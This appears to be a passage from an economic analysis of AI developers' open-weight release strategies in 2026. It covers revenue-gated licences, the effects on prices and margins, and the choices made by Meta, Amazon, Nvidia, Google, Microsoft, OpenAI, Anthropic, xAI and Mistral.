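Foster proposes *strategic market openness* as a name for this family of motives. The study applies the theory of global value chains, which economists developed to explain why companies outsource parts of production. Companies usually outsource work that earns little, so it is odd that AI developers hand out something so expensive to make. Foster's answer is that openness helps them keep control elsewhere, and the study sorts the results into five arrangements:

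- *Hierarchical*: a company builds AI into its own product and sells the whole under contract.
- *Captive platform*: customers rent a closed model, as with OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini.
- *Open platform*: a cloud such as Amazon's offers many developers' models and earns from the computers they run on.
- *Controlled openness*: the developer publishes weights but keeps back the data, and often attaches conditions.
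- *Openness*: the developer publishes nearly everything, often for academic or political reasons.

Foster expects this openness to last and perhaps grow, because the motives behind it are durable. The study draws on executives' statements and earlier surveys of models, so it can classify motives but not measure their strength. Seven months after the paper appeared, Meta launched Muse Spark without open weights, which suggests that a company's strategy can change faster than Foster expects.

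### What open models have done to prices and margins

If open models are making AI a cheap commodity, costs should fall for companies that buy AI and margins should shrink for companies that sell it. There is good evidence from 2026 that buyers' costs are falling, but not much that sellers' margins are shrinking.

Harvey, a startup that sells AI tools to lawyers, is the most detailed case. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. Its customers had begun using AI agents heavily, and OpenAI and Anthropic charged for that usage on top of their base fees. In August Harvey released its own model, built on Kimi K3, and its margin turned positive again. Harvey changed other things about its use of AI at the same time, so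 the new model may explain only part of the recovery.

Decagon, another startup, now sends 80% of its customers' queries to its own models. These companies still buy some access to closed models. Anthropic reminded investors at a forum that Harvey needed Claude Opus for its hardest tasks.

The leading sellers have kept growing. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. They also report that some people fear for closed developers' margins if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost. Lambert describes how revenue growth and pressure on margins can occur together. A task becomes much cheaper when an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open models thus limit what developers can charge for last year's abilities but leave the newest ones expensive, so a leading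 developer can tolerate the competition as long as it stays ahead.

Moonshot probably earned little or nothing from Harvey's recovery. Under Moonshot's licence, companies that sell access to the model itself need a separate agreement, but Harvey sells a legal product with the model inside. Unless Harvey uses a host that pays Moonshot, Harvey keeps the savings and another company collects the hosting fees. Cheaper AI benefits companies that sell the products and services used with it, and a startup without its own cloud is usually not one of them.

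Investors have been among the strongest advocates of open models. Lambert's reading list includes essays on the subject by Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, and by Christian Catalini, on the website of the venture firm a16z. Catalini argues that open models will prove useful as a complement to much of the existing economy. That may be right, but venture firms also hold shares in many companies that buy AI, and cheaper models make those shares more valuable. In his lecture, Lambert says one reason investors support openness is to protect their portfolio companies. Two other venture firms, Sequoia and General Catalyst, are funding startups' move to their own models.

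Financial markets seem to react differently to open and closed releases, though what that means is unclear. Björkegren studied 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed, and tracked American bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. He used a regression to separate the effects of releases with overlapping windows and to remove the general trend. In the simplest comparison, long-term government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. When both kinds were pooled, the change was close to zero. A model's test scores and distance from the frontier made no meaningful difference, nor did it matter among open models whether the developer was Chinese.

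One explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains differently. Another is that companies borrow more when they can build on free weights. The timing could also be coincidental, because the method works only if release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds. The gap between open and closed releases held up better in Björkegren's checks than the rise around open releases alone. Share prices would be more useful than bonds for judging how a release affects rivals. Björkegren found hints that shares in American AI companies did worse around open releases, but the data were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

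### Smaller, later or with conditions

A developer can keep part of the gain from a release and avoid some of the loss, most simply by releasing a smaller model. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In the worked example, if small models bring in 2% of the leader's revenue, opening one costs $30 million, less than the $50 million gain, so the leader would give away a small model while keeping its flagship closed. Foster compares such releases to the free version of a paid app, which attracts people who later want the better version.

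A developer can also wait before releasing the weights. According to Interconnected, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July as promised. Eleven days is enough to catch the rush of customers at launch, but not much more. Leading developers would have to wait far longer. If an old model still brings in 10% of the example's $10 billion, releasing it costs $150 million a year, three times the gain. A good old model may also take customers from the new one.

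The period in which a developer benefits from withholding weights is also shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each period of AI development, using tests suited to that period. The lag was 8.5 months for the first reasoning models and about 5 to 6 months for the coding agents that followed. If a developer waits six months to release a model's weights, an equally good open model may already exist, in which case the developer loses little by releasing the weights but also gets little attention for it.

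Developers sometimes delay releasing weights for safety rather than revenue. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu decided to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

A developer can also publish the weights but restrict commercial use. MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model requires written permission before any commercial use (ScanCode LicenseDB, *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, 2026). One user complained on Hugging Face that the licence had been much more reasonable six hours before the release. With its next model, M3, MiniMax allowed small businesses to use the weights after sending a single notice. The two licences suggest that MiniMax is testing how much it can ask for without driving users away.

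### Revenue-gated licences

The M3 terms are an example of a *revenue-gated licence*, which is free for most users but requires a separate agreement from firms above a set revenue. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* instead set its threshold by number of users, and required a special licence from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Only a handful of companies are that big, so the clause kept Llama from Meta's largest rivals and brought in little money. The thresholds in 2026 licences are low enough to apply to ordinary hosting companies.

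| Model | Who needs an agreement or review | Duty to show the model's name | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners |
| MiniMax M3 | Businesses whose products using the model earn over $20 million a year | All commercial users | Smaller commercial users send one notice; military use banned |
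| Muse Spark Open | Companies above $20 million, though accounts of the details differ | Products using the model | Acceptable-use policy; internal use allowed |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies above $10 billion must pass a security review | None reported | Otherwise close to the MIT licence |

Moonshot AI and MiniMax both set a $20 million revenue threshold in their licences, but they count different revenue. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The clause is aimed at companies that host the model for others, so a bank of any size can run Kimi K3 for its own staff without permission. MiniMax's licence counts only revenue from products that use the model, but its clause applies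 to any business that sells such products. A large software company would need permission for a product built on M3 that brought in more than $20 million, but if it built the same product on Kimi K3, it would only have to display the model's name.

The terms of Muse Spark Open are less clear. Meta's announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. In his article on the release, Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month across a company's whole business. His lecture slides from the following week give $20 million, with no period, and apply it to inference services (companies that run the model for others). The difference matters to a company with, say, $500 million in yearly revenue that wants to put the model in a product. Lambert adds that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is legally uncertain whether people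 can train other models on them.

GLM-5.3's licence is close to MIT apart from one clause for companies above $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Lambert describes that clause as requiring a security review, so it is not really an attempt to collect revenue. Most independent hosts fall below the threshold and can sell the model without paying Zhipu.

A gate can recover some of the money a developer loses by releasing weights. In the worked example, suppose half the usage that leaves the developer goes to outside hosts, and their agreements require them to pay the developer half their profit on it. The developer's loss drops from 15% of revenue to 11.25%, and the break-even point rises from $333 million to about $444 million. A growing follower would then keep releasing weights somewhat longer, but the leader would still lose more than $1.1 billion a year by doing so.

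Agreements with hosts can also change what customers may do with the model. The cloud company Databricks describes the Kimi models it offers as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot" and forbids customers to use the models or their output to build a competing AI system. The Kimi K3 licence contains no such ban, so someone who downloads those weights has more freedom than a customer who rents a Kimi model from Databricks.

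How much money license restrictions bring in depends on how many companies comply. Lambert expects many companies to ignore Meta's terms and thinks Meta will pursue only the worst cases. Large hosts are the easiest to hold to an agreement because they advertise which models they sell. A small company that uses the weights in its product without disclosing it is much harder to find.

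## Big technology firms

As of December 2026, Amazon and Nvidia release the weights of their best models, while Meta, Google and Microsoft release only those of smaller or older models. All five companies earn most of their money from something other than selling AI models, so outside income can't explain why only two of them release their best models' weights.

| Company | Best model | Best open-weight model | Distance between them | Main business |
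|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open | 25 points | Advertising |
| Amazon | Ergo | Ergo | None | Retail, cloud computing |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemma 4 | Probably 34 points or more | Advertising, cloud computing |
| Microsoft | MAI-Thinking-1 | Phi-4 series | No common score | Software, cloud computing |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3 Ultra | None | Chips |

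The scores are from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard at the end of October. Google's figure is inferred from a claim by Meta, which called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far. Muse Spark Open scored 25, so if Meta was right, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored no higher than that. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59.

### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies leaked online within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that let most companies use it commercially for free. During this period Meta released the weights of its best models, including Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

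Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that critics panned it and that Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions to raise some of its published test scores. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

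The next month, Zuckerberg announced a more cautious policy, saying Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). The new lab's first model came eight months later.

Meta released that model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, with narrower access than most closed models. People could use it in Meta's own apps, and a few partners got a private preview of the API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

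Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B but not those of Muse Spark, and its rank among its rivals doesn't explain the change. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it was released. Muse Spark was at most 66 days behind, because closed models had first reached its score in February. The two figures come from different indexes, but they put Meta in roughly the same position both times.

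Muse Spark was also not far enough ahead of its rivals to give Meta a special reason to guard it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 89.5%, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It led on a hard medical benchmark, but *Life After Llama* notes that it fell short in coding and agentic work.

Meta's spending and revenue plans had changed more than its rank. It expected to invest $115–135 billion in 2026, up from about $72 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). The article interpreted the closed release as a sign that Meta could tolerate fewer setbacks. In 2024, Zuckerberg had based his case for Llama on the fact that Meta didn't sell access to models, but by July 2026 it was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1. The software engineer Osmani welcomed that version but still wanted Meta to clarify its plans for open weights.

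In April, Meta had almost no model revenue to protect, though it hoped to earn some. Wang's arrival may also have mattered. He said in October that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. The new leadership and the new revenue plan came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### Zuckerberg's August essay

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published an essay called "The Future Is For Everyone". He argued that everyone else would be worse off if superintelligence were controlled by a few people, companies or governments, or by AI itself. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he wanted advanced AI to be widely distributed. He contrasted Meta with labs that build mainly for companies and governments.

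The essay also recommended changes in American policy, including building energy supply faster and reducing obstacles for open models. Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert reads the conditions in Meta's own licence for Muse Spark Open as covering the model's outputs, which would fit poorly with this principle.

404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* dismissed the essay as a defence of Meta's interests. It probably was one, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that the argument applies most strongly to the most powerful models, which Meta keeps closed. Giving away Muse Glimmer, which runs on a computer with a single graphics card, does little to change who controls superintelligence.

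Zuckerberg explained the timing by saying that Meta would resume some open releases now that the new lab was "up and running", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

Chinese competition is another possible reason for Meta's return to open weights. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes Chinese startups as leading in open-weight models. Zuckerberg said that American policy had to change for domestic companies to lead. But Meta had talked in April about opening later Muse models, and it must have begun work on Muse Glimmer before Kimi K3's weights came out. Competition probably had more effect on how prominently Meta promoted the return than on whether it happened.

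Zuckerberg and Wang had been in charge since before April, and Meta was still selling access to its models, but it now had more of them. In April, Muse Spark was the new lab's only model, so releasing its weights would have meant giving away the flagship. By August, Meta could release the weights of a small model and still have a better one to sell.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

The same pattern appeared on 12 October, when Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, and *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* (Bell, 2026) reports Meta's claim that it has caught up with its rivals. Meta sells Muse Wonder through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code. At launch, only Muse Code subscribers could use the Full version.

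Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for a given piece of text. The company already had a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, as well as the two Wonder models.

Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a reversal, which seems too strong. Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best models after Llama 4, starting with Muse Spark, and has since published only the weights of lesser models.

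Meta's Muse Spark Open did not retake the lead in open weights from Chinese labs. On the October leaderboard it was well behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. Its claim to be the best American open-weight model lasted 47 days, until Ergo beat it on 11 of the 12 benchmarks that Amazon reported. The two were nearly level on the twelfth.

### Why Amazon opened Ergo

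Amazon launched its Nova models in December 2024 and sold access to them through its cloud without publishing the weights. The company conceded in June 2026 that they had not caught up with the leaders. On 1 December it released Ergo, an open-weight model. Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, already offered more than 100 open-weight models, but Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, calls Ergo the first one that Amazon had built from scratch. Its licence lets organisations modify the model, pass it on and use it in commercial products without a fee, provided they follow an acceptable-use policy.

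Amazon says its customers asked for an open-weight model that they could run on their own hardware and train on their own data. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that they particularly wanted one from an American provider. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on AI models and chips, said their reasons were security, regulation and continuity of supply, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Companies unwilling to depend on a Chinese model previously had fairly poor options.

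This is the seller's account, but there are other signs of demand. Millward cites Databricks figures in which open-weight models' share of traffic through Databricks' gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks sells access to open models, so its customers may be keener on them than most.

Amazon's chips are part of how it makes money from a free model. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chip and 2,200 on Trainium3SR, a newer system that adds a second chip designed for fast output.

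Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon designed it alongside these chips and controls their supply. A rival cloud can sell the same model but may struggle to run it as fast. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt about how easily other companies could run it at first. So Amazon has a better chance of keeping the hosting business than Meta has with Muse Spark Open, which works on chips from several makers.

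Amazon also had little to lose, because its own models brought in much less money than the leaders' and Ergo doesn't yet threaten other developers' closed models, which Amazon sells. DeSantis said Ergo was close to the latest closed models, but Amazon's own tests suggest that it trails on long projects. Ergo scored 20.5 on Amazon's "ultra long horizon" tasks, compared with 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2.

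Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip business, told TechCrunch that the company's engineers like Claude for some work and choose Ergo when speed and cost matter most. This division suits Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and earns money when Anthropic's customers use Amazon's cloud. Releasing a free model as good as Claude would be a harder decision for Amazon.

### Nvidia's chips and open models

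Nvidia has a broader reason than Amazon to publish weights. It sells chips to many of the companies that train and run AI models, so it can gain from extra use of a free model on almost any cloud, while Amazon gains mainly when people run Ergo on Amazon's computers. Nvidia has released large open-weight models since Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024. It also publishes much of its training data, which helps other developers build models that will need chips.

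Its models can serve this purpose without being very good, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is far from the frontier. On coding tasks from Amazon's businesses, it scored 4.1 to Ergo's 65.4. Amazon ran that test and may not have set up a rival's model in the best way. But the gap was also wide on AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark of professional work, where an independent leaderboard lists Nemotron at 3.0 and Ergo at 70.0. Nemotron came much closer on another set of professional tasks, scoring 78.7 to Ergo's 86.2.

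Nvidia may also prefer not to compete too hard with its customers. A free Nvidia model as good as GPT-6 Astra would take business from OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. This is an inference from Nvidia's market position, and a simpler explanation is that it has put less effort into training models than the leaders have. Either way, the flagship model it publishes currently adds little to what people can do with downloaded models.

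### Google and Microsoft

Google has released the weights of its Gemma models and kept Gemini closed since the first Gemma release in February 2024. Gemma is a line of small models in the same class as Muse Glimmer. The main change to this policy has been the move to a permissive licence with Gemma 4.

Like Amazon, Google runs a large cloud business, designs its own AI chips and has plenty of other income, which are all reasons to release the weights of its best model. Unlike Amazon, Google is competing to build the leading model. If it released Gemini's weights, it would lose paid usage, and its rivals could put the same model in their own search engines and phones.

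Microsoft has a cloud and its own chips too. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) describes tuning its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, for its Maia 200 chip. The model has been in public preview on Microsoft's cloud since August. Microsoft also announced that customers of two outside hosts, Fireworks and Baseten, would be able to fine-tune its MAI models. That gives customers more control than an ordinary paid interface, but it doesn't mean they can download the models.

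The models Microsoft lets people download are much smaller. In March 2026 it released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which interprets images such as scientific charts. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026) explains that it combines an earlier Phi model with SigLIP-2, an image model published by Google. According to Neowin's *Microsoft releases Phi-4 15B, an open-weight AI model*, Microsoft doesn't promote the Phi series much because it concentrates on providing infrastructure for other companies' leading models.

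Microsoft may soon have a leading model of its own. In October it announced MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion at a time. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing power to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models.

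A base model has been through only the first stage of training, and OpenAI has since released better models than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, if Suleyman is right, Microsoft is a strong candidate to join the near-frontier developers. Its record gives little reason to expect it to publish the weights.

Microsoft publicly supports open weights and signed an open letter in favour of them with Meta and Nvidia. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* attributes this to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which can earn money from hosting many developers' models. Microsoft is also reducing its dependence on the closed labs. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that in July the company began using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features. Other companies' open releases help with both aims, and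 Microsoft can benefit from them without publishing its own best model.

Its stake in OpenAI may be another reason for restraint. 凤凰网 reports that the stake may be worth more than $100 billion. A free model that took OpenAI's customers would reduce that value. But Amazon's investment in Anthropic didn't prevent the release of Ergo, so such a stake is at most one consideration among several.

### Does other income lead to more releases?

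A company with other income can afford to give models away, and all five have done so. But other income doesn't reliably predict whether a company will release the weights of its best model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have a large cloud business, their own chips and a stake in a closed lab, but only Amazon has released the weights of its flagship. Meta is stronger evidence. Its advertising business paid for both Llama and Muse Spark, so that income can't explain why Meta stopped releasing the weights of its flagships.

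Rank is somewhat better at separating the open companies from the closed ones. Google, at the frontier, and Meta, about three months behind, are closed, while Amazon and Nvidia are further back and open. Microsoft is an exception because it keeps its best model closed even though none of its models is near the top of the rankings. Rank also doesn't explain why Meta changed its policy between Llama 3.1 and Muse Spark.

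How the company expects to earn money from its best model seems to matter more. Amazon and Nvidia can charge for the computers or chips that run a free model. Meta didn't sell access to Llama. Google now sells Gemini, Meta sells Muse Wonder and Microsoft sells its MAI models, so each would face cheaper copies of its own product if it released the weights.

This explanation was made after the fact and is based on five companies. It is also easy to infer a company's commercial plans from the same release decisions that the plans are supposed to explain. Amazon could provide a fairer test. If Ergo's successor overtakes Claude and Amazon still publishes the weights, then selling chips and cloud computing can outweigh the value of an exclusive model. If Amazon withholds the weights, then a model's rank against its competitors mattered more than Ergo's release suggests.

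### What founder control changes at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to Fortune, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. At Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, no shareholder has a majority of the votes, so a chief executive who gives away an expensive model has to keep the directors and large investors reasonably content.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta let him publish Llama's weights for years even though rivals earned more from selling access to their models. It also let him buy into Scale AI, rebuild the AI division around a new leader and withhold the weights of the next flagship model. Founder control therefore makes release policy depend heavily on one person's judgement, without making a company more open, and Meta's past releases are a weaker guide to its future ones as a result.

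Google and Amazon both complicate this account. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, yet its policy has been the steadiest of the five. One difference is that neither founder is chief executive. Amazon went from Nova to Ergo without a controlling shareholder, so dispersed ownership evidently doesn't prevent a sharp turn when there is a good commercial case. A founder's votes probably matter most when that case is weak or slow to pay off, as it was for Llama.

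Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). This could delay or stop a release. But he has enough votes to replace the company's directors, so their oversight would last only as long as he accepted it. He can therefore decide who gets the weights of Meta's models, although his essay warns against a few individuals controlling superintelligence.

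### Which flagships they have published

Big technology firms have released the weights of some flagship models, but most were not near the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B and Ergo are the clearest exceptions. Nvidia's flagship has open weights but is much weaker. Google has never released the weights of a Gemini flagship, and Microsoft's open-weight models have been small.

Amazon will probably be the next of these firms to release near-frontier weights, if it keeps to its new policy. Meta could also release the weights of Muse Wonder once it has a better model to sell. It released the weights of Muse Spark Open six months after the first Muse Spark, and a similar delay would put the release of Muse Wonder's weights in April 2027.

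## Venture-backed startups outside China

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only startups outside China within six months of the frontier, and both keep their best models closed. SpaceXAI, which is somewhat further behind, also keeps its newest Grok models closed but has published the weights of older ones. Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI publish the weights of their best models, but in autumn 2026 none of the three had much more than half the leader's score on the Artificial Analysis index.

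SpaceXAI can draw on its parent's rocket and satellite business, but the other five have to earn back their investors' money from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has. The challengers give a model away and charge for hosting, customising or installing it, often for governments and companies that don't want to depend on a closed developer.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

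OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab that encouraged its researchers to publish. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) dates its retreat from openness to 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February and published the full weights in November, after seeing no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions.

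OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, which it began selling through a paid interface in June 2020. It gave three reasons at the time: sales would pay for research, most users couldn't run such a large model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. The second reason is now much weaker, because hosting companies run large open models for anyone who pays. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept even the model's size secret, citing competition as well as safety. It still published some specialised models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper.

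DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the license terms as Apache 2.0 plus a usage policy. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible".

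OpenAI gave up little with this release. In its own tests, the larger model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model it had sold since April. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini.

In October 2025 OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss tuned to check content against a written policy. gpt-oss is the only OpenAI entry in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which runs to August 2026. OpenAI announced four new closed GPT models between 22 September and 26 October 2026. People still use gpt-oss. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, it is the second most used American open model, although it ranks only 19th (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

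Not everyone at OpenAI shares Altman's regret. In a July 2026 post on X, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company's head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate. The post is not company policy, but OpenAI has done nothing since that contradicts it.

### Anthropic's unbroken record

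Anthropic has never released the weights of any Claude model. Forlini's list of American companies that offer open models includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. Anthropic published a statement on open weights in July 2026.

Money alone would be reason enough for Anthropic to withhold the weights of its current models. In the earlier worked example, a release cost the developer 15% of model revenue in lost profit. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, that would be nearly $10 billion a year. The example's percentages are invented, but even a tenth of that loss would be far more than a release could plausibly bring in.

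Commercial loss can't be much of a reason for Anthropic to withhold the weights of its retired models, since they earn nothing and free models have long since matched the oldest of them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to publish them. It may have safety concerns, or it may not want rivals to study how it builds models.

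Anthropic does give away things that make Claude more useful. Its Model Context Protocol, published in November 2024, is a free standard for connecting AI models to other software, and competitors use it too. A company can increase demand for its product by making the product's complements cheap, which is also why Amazon publishes a model. For Anthropic, the model is the product and the connections to other software are the complement.

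### How long Grok takes to come out

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, has two open releases with firm dates.

| Model | Launch | Weights released | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | About 4½ months | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 (the release was called Grok 2.5) | August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | Just over a year | Custom, with a ban on training other models |

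Grok-1 was still xAI's newest announced model when the company released its weights, though xAI announced Grok-1.5 eleven days later. Less than three weeks before the release, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, so he had a reason to look more open than OpenAI that was unrelated to selling Grok. By the time xAI released Grok 2's weights, it had already launched Grok 3 and Grok 4.

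Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release Grok 3's weights in about six months. It is unclear whether it did. Even on schedule, the release would have come about a year after the model's launch.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 13 August 2026 without its weights. Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, suggests that, based on past practice, SpaceXAI could release the weights after several newer versions have come out, and that the same would probably apply to Grok 4.7. If the delay falls between those of Grok-1 and Grok 2, the weights of Grok 4.6 would appear between late December 2026 and August 2027. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two releases, and the delay was longer for the second.

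Releasing a model's weights after a year adds almost nothing to the spread of new abilities. Lambert's timeline includes no Grok models. DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro on the same day as Grok 4.6, at less than a seventh of the price according to Lv, so anyone who wanted a strong downloadable model did not need to wait for Musk to release Grok's weights.

### Mistral's best models have not always been open

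Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, became known for releasing the weights of small models that performed unusually well for their size. Within months, it started keeping the weights of its best models private.

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium | December 2023 | Closed, and stronger than Mixtral |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
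| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open weights, but commercial use needed a paid licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Open weights, custom licence |

Mistral comes closest to the pattern of a startup withholding its weights as it succeeded and releasing them as it fell behind. It presented its first Large model as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API, and on the same day announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. By the time it released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, Mistral was well behind the leaders.

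Large 2 is a partial exception, because Mistral described it as on a par with the best models of the day and still published the weights, relying on the licence to protect its sales. Mistral also faced stronger Chinese competition when it released Large 3 than when it released its closed models. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, a European company could hardly charge much for a closed model that was no better than a free one.

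Mistral released Large 4 much as Moonshot released Kimi K3, with a paid preview first and the weights later. The preview opened on 6 October 2026. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) notes that the preview announcement used the term "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation still listed the weights and the licence as coming soon. Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

Mistral Large 4's licence is tighter than Large 3's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, describes it as a modified MIT licence with one large exception. A business that sells hosted access to models, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. Kimi K3's licence has a similar rule with a $20 million revenue threshold, but Mistral's applies to hosts of any size. Other companies can use Large 4 internally or build it into a product without a separate agreement.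 It is unclear whether this covers products that let customers prompt the model freely, because the licence doesn't define how much control over the inputs customers may have.

This protects Mistral's hosting business from unlicensed copies but not from competing models. Mistral roughly halved its prices between the preview and the release, from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens and from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens. Cornelißen reports that an average task from the Artificial Analysis index costs $2.06 with Large 4, compared with $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

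Besides low-priced tokens, Mistral sells "sovereign AI", its slogan for AI that a customer can run under its own control and its own country's laws. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. It also offers cloud computing capacity, and it customises systems for banks, manufacturers, energy companies and public bodies. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company in January 2026. A customer like that will pay for installation and support even when the weights are free, and part of what it buys is the ability to keep the weights if relations sour.

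### Who made Inkling 2 and Beam

Two of the open models that Amazon compared with Ergo in December 2026 come from young American startups. Thinking Machines Lab made Inkling 2 Small, and Reflection AI made Beam.

| | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Thinking Machines | Mistral | Reflection AI |
| Launch | 5 November 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
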